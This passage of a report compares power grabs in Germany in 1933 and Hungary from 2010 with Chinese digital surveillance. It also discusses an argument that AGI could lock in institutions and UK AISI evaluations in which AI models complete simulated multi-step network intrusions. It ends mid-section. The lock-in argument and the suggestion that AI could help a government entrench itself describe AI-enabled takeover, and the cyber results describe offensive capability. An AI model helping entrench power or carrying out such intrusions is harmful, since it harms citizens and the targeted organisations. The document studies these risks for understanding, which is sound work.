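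The attempt left Erdoğan in office and gave him a chance to strengthen his position. He called it a gift from God, and his government dismissed large numbers of soldiers, civil servants and judges. Powell and Ben Hammou note that leaders who are already becoming more autocratic often use failed coups this way. Opposition supporters had also faced the tanks, to defend elections as well as the president, and they now lived under a government with fewer checks on its power.

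## Many institutional changes at once in Germany in 1933 and Hungary from 2010

Unlike the Turkish plotters, a party that already governs can change institutions openly. But courts, unions, newspapers and other parties may each resist, and together they may be strong enough to stop the changes. Adolf Hitler's government disabled almost all of them between February and July 1933, by decree, legislation and violence. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made its changes over about three years from 2010, acting through parliament and leaving its opponents free to stand for election.

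### Twenty weeks in Germany

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a coalition cabinet with only two other Nazis. On 27 February an arsonist burned out the Reichstag parliament building, and the government blamed the Communists. Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day.

| Date in 1933 | What the government did | What its opponents lost |
|---|---|---|
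| 28 February | Suspended freedom of speech, assembly and association, and began detaining people without trial | Newspapers, meetings and the chance that a court would free a prisoner |
| 5–9 March | Took over the states it did not yet control | The police forces of those states |
| 23 March | Got the Reichstag to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even against the constitution | The power to vote a law down |
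| 7 April | Began dismissing Jews and political opponents from public posts | Allies in the courts and ministries |
| 2 May | Sent stormtroopers to occupy trade union offices and arrest union leaders | The means to organise a general strike |
| 22 June to 14 July | Banned the Social Democrats, pressed the other parties to dissolve, and made the Nazi party the only legal one | Any lawful organisation that could replace the government |

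The order of these changes mattered. In March 1920 a general strike had helped defeat a right-wing coup in Berlin within days. By May 1933 the unions would have had to strike without a free press, public meetings or friendly police, and with millions of people out of work. Their leaders had instead tried to stay on tolerable terms with the government, and urged members to join its May Day celebrations, the day before the stormtroopers arrived. When the government banned the Social Democrats in June, no free unions remained to strike in their support.

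The Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes cast. In the election of 5 March, the Nazis and their Nationalist allies had won 340 of 647 seats, about 53%. The act passed by 444 votes to 94. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, because they were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also missing. If all 107 had attended and voted no, the act would still have received 69% of the vote. The decisive votes came from the Catholic Centre Party and some smaller parties, whose deputies had to pass armed stormtroopers to reach their seats. Intimidation probably affected the result more by pressuring deputies to vote yes than by keeping opponents away.

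### Three years in Hungary

*Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary* (Lundgren and Fischerová, 2013) gives the fullest count of what Orbán's government did. The report was written for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Scheppele (2013), an American scholar who had worked at Hungary's Constitutional Court in the 1990s, gave a second account to a US government commission.

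In April 2010, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democrat ally won 52.7% of the vote. A strictly proportional system would have given them about 203 of the 386 seats, enough to govern. They got 262 by Lundgren and Fischerová's count and 263 by Scheppele's, more than the 258 needed to change the constitution. Scheppele blamed this on two old rules that nobody had designed for Fidesz. The election law of 1990 gave the winner extra seats to make stable governments easier to form, and the constitution allowed parliament's single chamber to amend it with one two-thirds vote.

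| What parliament did | Count |
|---|---|
| Amendments to the old constitution | 12, from May 2010 to December 2011 |
| Time from tabling the new constitution to adopting it | 35 days, 14 March to 18 April 2011 |
| "Cardinal" laws, which need a two-thirds vote to pass or change | about 30 by mid-2013 |
| Amendments to the new constitution | 4 by March 2013 |
| All laws and amendments to laws | 589 by the end of 2012 |

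Scheppele told the commission that all twelve early amendments came in the government's first year, but by the dates that Lundgren and Fischerová list, they took about eighteen months. One amendment, in July 2010, removed a rule that four-fifths of parliament had to agree before anyone could start drafting a new constitution. An earlier government had added that rule in 1995, but two-thirds of parliament could repeal it.

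Counts of the cardinal laws also differ. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, found more than 50 references to them in the constitution (*Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary*, 2011). Lundgren and Fischerová counted about 26 subjects, presumably because several references can concern the same subject.

Hungary's parliament enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed the nominating committee so that the governing parties controlled it. By March 2013, those parties had chosen eight or nine of the 15 judges by two-thirds votes. The court lost most of its power to review budgets and taxes. In the ordinary courts, parliament cut the retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed at least 270 judges, many in senior posts. It ended the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, by renaming the court and requiring its head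 to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights didn't count toward that requirement.

In Hungary, a new media authority replaced the old regulators, and the prime minister chose its president for a nine-year term. In July 2010, parliament dismissed five members of the election committee whom the previous parliament had elected to four-year terms five months earlier. It later cut its own seats from 386 to 199, raised the share filled by single-member constituencies from 46% to 53%, and wrote the constituency boundaries into a law that only a two-thirds vote could change.

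The new election law also changed how constituency votes counted toward a party's national list. Suppose one candidate beats another by 30,000 votes to 20,000. The old system added the loser's 20,000 votes to the national total for the loser's party. The new system does that too, but it also credits the winner's party with the roughly 10,000 votes its candidate did not need to win.

### The mandate and its limits

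Orbán called the election a "revolution through the ballot box" and said it gave him a clear mandate for profound change. His government argued that parliament, as the body that makes the constitution, could adopt any amendment, even one that overruled the Constitutional Court.

Some of the changes were less unusual than critics suggested. Cardinal laws had existed in Hungary since 1989, and the Venice Commission noted that France and Austria have something similar. The Commission also welcomed the new constitution's commitment to democracy and the rule of law. The old constituencies varied so much in size that the Constitutional Court had found them unlawful, and most Hungarians wanted a smaller parliament.

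In December 2012 the court annulled most of a set of "transitional" rules that parliament had passed a year earlier alongside the constitution. The Hungarian government replied that the objection was purely formal, because the court had only complained that constitutional rules appeared in two documents. Parliament then wrote most of the rules into the constitution. Lundgren and Fischerová answered that the court had also allowed parliament to put these rules in ordinary laws, which the court could then have reviewed.

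They accepted that the government's general position "may be formally correct," but objected that a two-thirds rule exists to make parties seek wide agreement, and that a party with two-thirds of the seats still has a duty to seek it. The public had little say either. Voters received a questionnaire with twelve questions on subjects such as taxes on child-rearing and life imprisonment, but none about the draft, and only about 900,000 of eight million replied. Scheppele added that Fidesz had not campaigned on replacing the constitution, and that its popularity fell steadily once it began to do so.

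The mandate is a good answer to the charge that Fidesz acted unlawfully in 2010 and 2011, but a much weaker defence of rules meant to bind whoever won later. The Venice Commission warned that elections mean less as more policies need a two-thirds vote to change. When the government presented this opinion as mild, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, objected that the diplomatic wording described a danger to democratic structures. According to *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012), the combined changes left the government with very few checks on its own power, but let it put loyalists in long-term posts from which they could veto its successors' decisions.

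### Measures that combine

The rules for a new head of court administration show how this worked. Parliament elected the head by a two-thirds vote for nine years, a long term that might protect the holder from political pressure. If parliament could not agree on a successor, the head stayed in office, which avoided a vacancy. Together, these rules meant a third of the members could keep a loyal official in place indefinitely. That official could appoint judges and move cases from one court to another.

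Scheppele has called Hungary a "Frankenstate", assembled from pieces that each look reasonable in the country they came from. An assessor who checks the pieces separately can miss the danger of combining them. Suppose there are three independent ways to bring an unlawful measure before a court, and each works half the time. The chance that at least one works is 87.5%. Closing one of them lowers it to 75%, a loss of 12.5 percentage points, so an assessor who judges the three closures separately and adds up the losses will expect to lose 37.5 points. Closing all three lowers the chance to zero, a loss of 87.5 points.

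Hungary moved partly in the same direction. Until 2012, anyone could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. Parliament abolished this right, which few European countries have. A quarter of the members of parliament could still request a review, but the opposition's third of the seats was divided between the left and the far right, who would have had to cooperate. The remaining route was through the ombudsman, an official whom parties on both sides had elected in 2007. He requested more than 25 reviews, but his term was due to end in September 2013, when Fidesz would be able to choose his successor.

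Making the changes quickly also creates a backlog in the courts. Suppose a government passes 40 linked measures a year, evenly spaced, and a court that always rules against it can decide ten cases a year. Then suppose both become five times faster, so the government passes 200 measures a year and the court can decide 50 cases.

| | Measures a year | Decisions a year | Undecided after a year | Share decided | Time to clear the backlog |
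|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 3 years |
| Both five times faster | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% | 3 years |

The backlog grows five times as fast, but the court still decides a quarter of the measures and would still need three years to clear the rest if the government stopped adding more. Someone whose case is in the queue therefore waits as long as before.

The number matters more if control requires a fixed number of measures in force. Suppose the government needs 100 to bring every important institution under its influence. The first government gains 30 a year and needs 40 months, so if it started at the beginning of a four-year term, it would finish shortly before the next election. The second gains 150 a year and needs eight months. Elections still come every four years, and people may still need months to form a party or organise a national protest. A gain that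 the government and the court share, but voters don't, can therefore decide the outcome.

The proportion is the better guide if the number of measures can grow without limit and each does about the same harm. Neither figure matters much if the court can choose its cases and the whole plan depends on a few measures. For example, if there are 40 measures and 35 of them depend on the other five, a court that decides ten cases a year is fast enough if it hears those five first.

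### Too many cases, or too little power

Outside bodies struggled to keep up with the changes in Hungary. Members of the Council of Europe's assembly asked for an inquiry in January 2011. Lundgren and Fischerová visited that July and found that they could not yet judge the new system because most of the cardinal laws did not exist. They reported in June 2013, nearly two and a half years after the request, and noted that the situation had kept changing while they worked. Parliament passed its long fourth amendment to the new constitution in 31 days, although the Council of Europe's secretary general had asked it to wait for the Venice Commission's advice.

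Their draft resolution eventually assessed the measures together. It said that each concern was serious enough to deserve close scrutiny, but that the "sheer accumulation of reforms" stood out. The assembly then voted on 25 June 2013 not to open formal monitoring, as The Orange Files' *Venice Commission Criticism of the Fundamental Law and the Fourth Amendment* records. More lawyers or faster analysis would not have changed that vote unless they had also changed members' minds.

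The Constitutional Court's record is even harder to explain by overload. The court ruled against the government repeatedly, usually by ten votes to five, but parliament could change the constitution it applied. On 28 October 2010 the court annulled a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay for public officials. About three weeks later parliament took away most of the court's power to review taxes, then passed a similar tax. In May 2011 the court used its remaining power to annul that one too. Later, after the court had objected to rules on churches, homelessness, student contracts and the definition of a family, parliament put them into the constitution.

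Delay did damage in some cases. Hungary's Constitutional Court rejected the early retirement of judges in July 2012, and the European Court of Justice did so that November, but by then the judges had left. By mid-2013 the government had not fully carried out either ruling. But overload matters most where court rulings are final, and a court with five times as many staff would still have lost most of these disputes.

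### The election of April 2026

Orbán won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, each time with two-thirds of the seats. *Continuity with Deficiencies*, an early legal analysis of the new constitution, warned of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacked the majority to amend it. An opposition that won 55% of the seats would have taken office with many officials it could not replace and laws it could not change.

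On 12 April 2026, Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, points out that 54% of the vote gave Tisza about 70% of the seats, and that the same share had given Fidesz 68% four years earlier. The electoral bias that had kept Orbán in power thus gave his opponents enough seats to reverse Fidesz's institutional changes. Under a proportional system, Tisza would have had about 107 seats, enough to form a government but not to reverse those changes.

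*How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) describes a tipping point in the election system. Any party that won enough rural constituencies received a far larger share of seats than of votes. Opposition coalitions had seldom campaigned outside the larger cities. Magyar spent two years touring the countryside, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, and swept it as Orbán used to. This fits the strategy-stealing argument fairly well, except that Orbán's opponents took sixteen years to copy him, and Magyar had learned how the system worked during twenty years in Orbán's party.

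Magyar's government took office in May and also moved fast. It suspended the news service of public television and radio and closed an office that Orbán's critics saw as a tool for intimidating them. On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok and bar anyone who had served twelve years in parliament from standing again. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). A new age limit would also remove four constitutional judges, including the court's president, according to Zaikova's *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*.

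Other parts of the amendment would limit what any government could do, including Magyar's. ProTV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that it reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority and restores the Constitutional Court's power over budgets and taxes. But Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era. Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed, thought they were justified if they opened the way to a new constitutional order. Magyar defended them by pointing to his two-thirds mandate, much as Orbán had done for his own changes, though Magyar had at least promised during the campaign to remove the president. Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president* reports that he also said work on a new constitution, with public participation, would begin in the autumn.

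Orbán's control survived three elections, and reversing it took a majority that few parties ever win. Some of it may outlast his defeat, since *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) describes compromised institutions, officials who remain in office with veto powers, and an empty treasury. In ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele asks the new government to reform the Constitutional Court, judicial checks and the electoral system. Reforming the electoral system would mean giving up the rules that produced Magyar's majority.

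No election could have done the same in Germany, because after July 1933 voters had no other party to choose. Nazi rule ended only with military defeat in 1945. Halmai (2018) stresses in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* that Hungary after 2010 became neither a single-party state nor a police state. That difference explains how long each takeover lasted better than the number of institutions involved or the speed of the changes does.

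### What better planning could add

Both governments made these changes with human staff and, in Germany's case, typewriters, so changing many institutions at once was feasible, though rare. The Nazis combined a parliamentary majority with coercion, while Fidesz had enough votes to do it without violence. An earlier Hungarian coalition of Socialists and Liberals had the same legal power as Fidesz from 1994 to 1998, when it held two-thirds of the seats, but it chose to use that power to make replacing the constitution harder.

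Better planning could still make such takeovers faster and more orderly. By 29 November 2011, a month before the new constitution took effect, the Hungarian parliament had passed only seven of the 19 cardinal laws it needed. It rushed many of the rest through on 31 December. AI systems could draft all such laws in advance, check that they are consistent, and prepare a replacement for each one that a court is likely to strike down. A more serious change would be a plan that used ordinary laws, budgets and appointments to achieve with 51% of the seats what took Fidesz two-thirds. Many more governments could then attempt it. Nobody has shown that such a plan would work, and a court with final authority might stop it.

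Fidesz would have kept its advantage over the opposition even if both had had equal access to planning tools. Its advantage came from holding office, like that of the council chair who set the order of votes. From 2010 to the end of 2012, Hungary's parliament adopted 199 of the 260 bills that individual government members proposed, and one of the 354 from the opposition.

AI would help opponents with some parts of their response more than others. Scheppele said that even Hungarian lawyers could not keep up with thousands of pages of new law. AI could help a great deal with reading those pages and finding measures that have a combined effect. It would do less to speed up a hearing or persuade foreign politicians to act, and nothing to make a government obey a ruling. By May 1933, people in Germany had little trouble seeing what was happening, but they had lost the organisations they needed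 to respond.

The Nazi takeover in Germany destroyed every rival party and opened the way to a war and a genocide that killed tens of millions of people. In Hungary, Fidesz eventually lost its advantage over the other parties, and its opponents gained the powers it had created. Other people's losses were harder to reverse. For example, a judge whom parliament forced to retire at 62 in 2012 was 76 when Orbán lost, six years past the old retirement age of 70.

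## Digital surveillance in China and the prevention of organised opposition

In 1933 the German government had to break up existing unions and parties, while China's government tries to stop such organisations from forming. Over the past 25 years the government and its citizens have both gained the internet, mobile phones and social media, which help people with the same complaint find one another and help the police find them. Researchers have measured this contest unusually well, using county budgets, arrest records and millions of social media posts.

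### Waiting for someone else

Someone who hates the government may still praise it in public if she would lose her job for protesting alone. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) calls this preference falsification. Because so many people do it, a government that looks unshakeable can collapse after the opposition appears to grow slightly. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran said that uprisings would not surprise us if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. A few weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

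Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described each person by the number of others who must join a riot before he will. Unlike a feasibility threshold, which belongs to a task, this joining threshold belongs to a person. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody else would join. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

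The same example shows what a government could do to the original crowd.

| What changes | How many riot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 50 | 50 |
| Police detain the person with threshold 0 | 0 |
| A censor hides the first broken window from everyone else | 1 |
| Fear of punishment raises every threshold by one | 0 |

Arresting someone with a low threshold does far more to stop a riot from spreading than arresting someone at random. But communication can restart a stalled riot. If the crowd that stopped at one rioter sees a live video of ten people rioting across town, and counts them toward their thresholds, everyone with a threshold of 10 or less will join, and the rest will follow.

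Granovetter also considered a more realistic crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about four people riot if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is 12, but almost everyone does if it is 13. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences, because somebody may join before their threshold is reached and fill a gap in the sequence. A government that relies on removing one crucial person would therefore often fail to prevent a riot.

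### One officer for every 180 people

Before computers, finding the people with low thresholds took a lot of labour. In 1989 East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimates, 170,000 to 190,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. That is about one staff member for every 180 people and one informant for every 90. To match those ratios, China would need almost eight million staff and more than 15 million informants.

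Even this did not save the East German government. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October. The Stasi had identified many of the organisers, but by then the authorities had to choose between shooting into a huge crowd and letting it pass, and they let it pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues that in-person surveillance, including the use of informants, damages trust and economic growth and creates a large bureaucracy that may itself threaten the ruler. His later research, presented at a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from political participation. He argued that digital surveillance can expand quickly without much resistance because people find it less intrusive.

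However, China still relies on people to follow up digital surveillance in person. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a system that combines digital tools with grassroots organisations.

### What the censors remove

Chinese censorship has also employed many people. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reported that each website employed up to 1,000 censors, and that the state added 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors and an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members". Automatic keyword filters were not enough, because people easily evaded them. For example, users who could not write "harmonious society", the name of an official policy, would write "river crab", which sounds much the same in Chinese.

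Censorship is hard to study because censors delete the evidence. King and colleagues therefore downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly whether each was still online. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of about 127,000. The censors removed about 13% of posts, mostly within 24 hours.

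The researchers then looked at 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event involved protest, or people who had organised protests before, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. When the event was a government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower during the burst. Posts that harshly criticised leaders were as likely to be removed as posts that praised them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Censors removed much of the discussion, although the rumour had nothing to do with the state. On a local website, they also removed posts supporting an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported him too. They probably did so because he had a record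 of organising people.

In Granovetter's terms, the censors were hiding early acts of unrest that could lead others to join, while leaving complaints alone. The study could not measure self-censorship, the effect of arresting bloggers, or posts that filters blocked before they appeared. It also covers only six months, before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012 and tightened censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism* notes a rival view that censors mainly remove news that threatens the regime's legitimacy.

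### Arrests instead of welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) distinguished two information problems. Citizens do not know how many others share their anger, and rulers do not know which citizens are angriest. A ruler who cannot identify radicals has to keep everyone fairly content, for example with welfare spending, but one who can may find it cheaper to arrest them.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The project reached different places at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it.

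| What Xu measured | Years | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| County spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 1994–2007 | 4% to 12% higher |
| Recorded political detentions per county | 2006–2017 | about 0.1 more a year, against an average of 0.13 |

The second result is nearly a doubling of the average, but it amounts to only about 60 extra recorded detentions a year across the 660 counties that piloted street cameras. Human rights groups compiled the underlying lists, which are certainly incomplete. The spending result uses only two years of data from after the first systems were finished. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, as Xu's theory predicts.

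By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. Xu could not tell whether the police had run out of dissidents to arrest or dissidents had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that the effects of surveillance may also fade because people comply less as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk.

### Facial recognition and the weather

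Police buy more facial recognition where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, therefore used a cause of protest that the police did not control, the weather. When protests break out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a particular prefecture (an administrative area that usually contains several counties) also protest.

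"AI-tocracy" combined weather records with 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and with government purchasing contracts. Weather that favoured unrest increased it less where the police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had also bought cameras, although cameras alone made no detectable difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce the weather's effect, which makes it less likely that the police purchases were simply a sign of a well-run prefecture.

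Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks. This is the clearest evidence that machines have eased the labour limit the Stasi faced. But the unrest data come from news reports, which miss some protests, and the main estimate is only moderately precise. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

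### Language models, in use and on paper

King and colleagues thought in 2013 that no automatic method could match the human censors. When migrant workers rioted in Zengcheng, someone had to separate posts about the riot from posts about the town's lychee harvest. A language model can now make that kind of distinction, so it could replace much of the censors' reading.

The best-documented use is censorship in chatbots. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions far more often than American ones. These refusals limit what people can learn from a chatbot but do not identify anyone.

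Evidence about monitoring is weaker. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) described a database of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive material, including complaints about pollution, fraud and labour disputes. Its newest entries dated from December 2024, but nobody established who had built it or whether censors were using the resulting system. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a tool that would supposedly search foreign social media for protests and report to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm those claims. In October 2025 it described other users, apparently connected with the Chinese government, who had asked for help drafting proposals to monitor social media and track the movements of Uyghurs. Proposals and sales material are evidence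 of intentions but not of how well the tools work, and no study comparable to Xu's or Beraja's has measured the effect of language models on protest.

### Blank sheets of paper

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed at least ten people. The city had been under Covid restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed the restrictions had delayed the rescue, though officials denied this. Within days crowds were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a keyword filter to detect.

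People organised on the same networks that the police monitored. They copied and altered videos faster than censors could remove them, and sent footage to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who posted it on Twitter for anyone who could get round the national firewall. Lockdown had also made preference falsification less effective at hiding discontent, since people could guess that their neighbours were fed up too. A video from one city could then prompt people to protest in another city where nobody had been willing to go first.

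Surveillance worked better after the protests. Police checked phones for foreign apps, used location data to identify people who had been near the protests, and detained some of them. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened the decision, though the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. The protesters gained a change of policy but did not form a lasting organisation.

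### Rulers who cannot hear

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could leave autocrats worse informed. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes through elections, a free press and open argument. An autocrat who suppresses these may hope to use machine learning to find out what people think, but the system is trained on the words and behaviour of frightened people. Its output may confirm what he already believes, and the decisions he bases on it shape the next round of data.

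Xu acknowledged a version of this problem. More repression may teach people to hide their views, although rulers can limit this effect by keeping arrests inconspicuous. The censorship that King and colleagues found would also preserve some information, because officials could still read complaints about themselves. And a camera can recognise a known activist even if she hides her views.

The argument is therefore stronger against using AI to govern than against using it to prevent protests. A government can be badly wrong about the economy or an epidemic and still stop a petitioner from boarding a train. Its mistakes matter most when they anger so many people at once that arresting the boldest no longer prevents protests, as happened in Leipzig.

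### A government that never dies

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a much longer period, in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially everything a human can. Institutions usually change because their leaders die, successors want different things, or rivals defeat them. An institution run by AGI could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies identical. It could staff itself with systems that pursue those goals, and check their decisions against the original record. The paper argues that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

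This is a claim about what would be possible, and it depends on several assumptions. AGI must exist, and its makers must be able to give it goals that it will reliably keep. The institution must have no outside rival strong enough to overthrow it. Someone must also acquire the power in the first place, whether through the original agreement or by any other means.

This goes far beyond the Chinese evidence. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance cut the annual risk by a quarter, that chance would rise to 47%. This is a generous assumption, based on the proportion by which facial recognition weakened the effect of weather on protests. A 50% chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. Better detection of protesters could not achieve that alone, because governments also fall to succession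 struggles, defeat in war and military coups. The argument depends on AGI removing nearly all of these risks together.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace's objection is also relevant here, because a system that preserves its founders' goals may also preserve their mistakes. Those mistakes might ruin the institution, or merely make life under it worse for a very long time.

### Holding power without a better plan

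The measured Chinese systems matched faces, sorted posts and sent alerts, but they did no planning, and officials decided what to do. The systems also served a party that had held power since 1949. An opposition movement with the same cameras could not use them to seize power, because it would have no police to act on what they showed. Surveillance may even make some seizures of power harder, since Xu suggests that a ruler who can prevent protests relies less on the army and so faces less risk of a coup.

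States could prevent organised opposition for long periods with paper files and informants, but this took enormous resources. Digital surveillance requires fewer resources and has perhaps made such prevention possible in a country as large as China. Citizens and the state both obtained the underlying technology, but only the state can read the other side's messages. AI tools that help citizens coordinate would not remove this advantage if the tools ran on networks that the police control.

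Both sides have become better at countering each other. People evade filters with puns and blank paper, and the police respond with better software. In ordinary years the state seems to be ahead, because it can deal with a few bold people at a time. It loses much of that advantage when a shared grievance simultaneously makes everyone more willing to join a protest.

The party kept its power throughout, so by that measure the outcome did not change, but surveillance still affected people who never protested. Xu estimated that counties that piloted the street cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would have had otherwise.

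## Long cyber operations by AI systems, available to attackers and defenders

In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same skill, unlike in surveillance, where the Chinese police can read an activist's messages but she can't read theirs. An AI system that can find a way into a company's network can help a thief break in or help the company's staff close the gap. Many cyber attacks are long operations in which one failure can stop everything that follows. Researchers can run the same attack on a simulated network many times and count how often it works, so cyber attacks are better measured than any other long plan in this comparison.

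### Thirty-two steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database and groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

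AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off, but none finished the whole attack. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A few weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions in ten attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed the attack on a second simulated network,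 which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts.

The average number of steps completed doesn't show where attempts failed. Three of Mythos Preview's first ten attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. In the simple model of a plan with *n* equally difficult steps, Mythos Preview's overall average of 22 would imply a success rate of about 97.6% per step and a 46% chance of finishing, while Opus 4.6's average would imply about 95.3% per step and a 22% chance. Both AI systems finished less often than that. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but it seems more likely that a few steps are much harder than the others and that most attempts end at one of them. If so, an AI system that becomes able to get past the hardest step can go from almost never finishing to finishing fairly often without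 improving at anything else.

AISI's network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

### A network with no planted way in

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately built attack route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

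It published the results on 1 December 2026. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
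| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This jump is much sharper than the one on The Last Ones, and it made some recent judgements out of date. In June, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab concluded in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) that AI systems were far from reliable at carrying out attacks from start to finish. In September, the testing company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. "Hardened" covers a wide range of networks, so Irregular and AISI may both be right.

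AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Some of the usual Windows protections were off, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, but without passwords, so the test measured what an intruder could do after getting partway in. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

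### Success half the time, or four times in five

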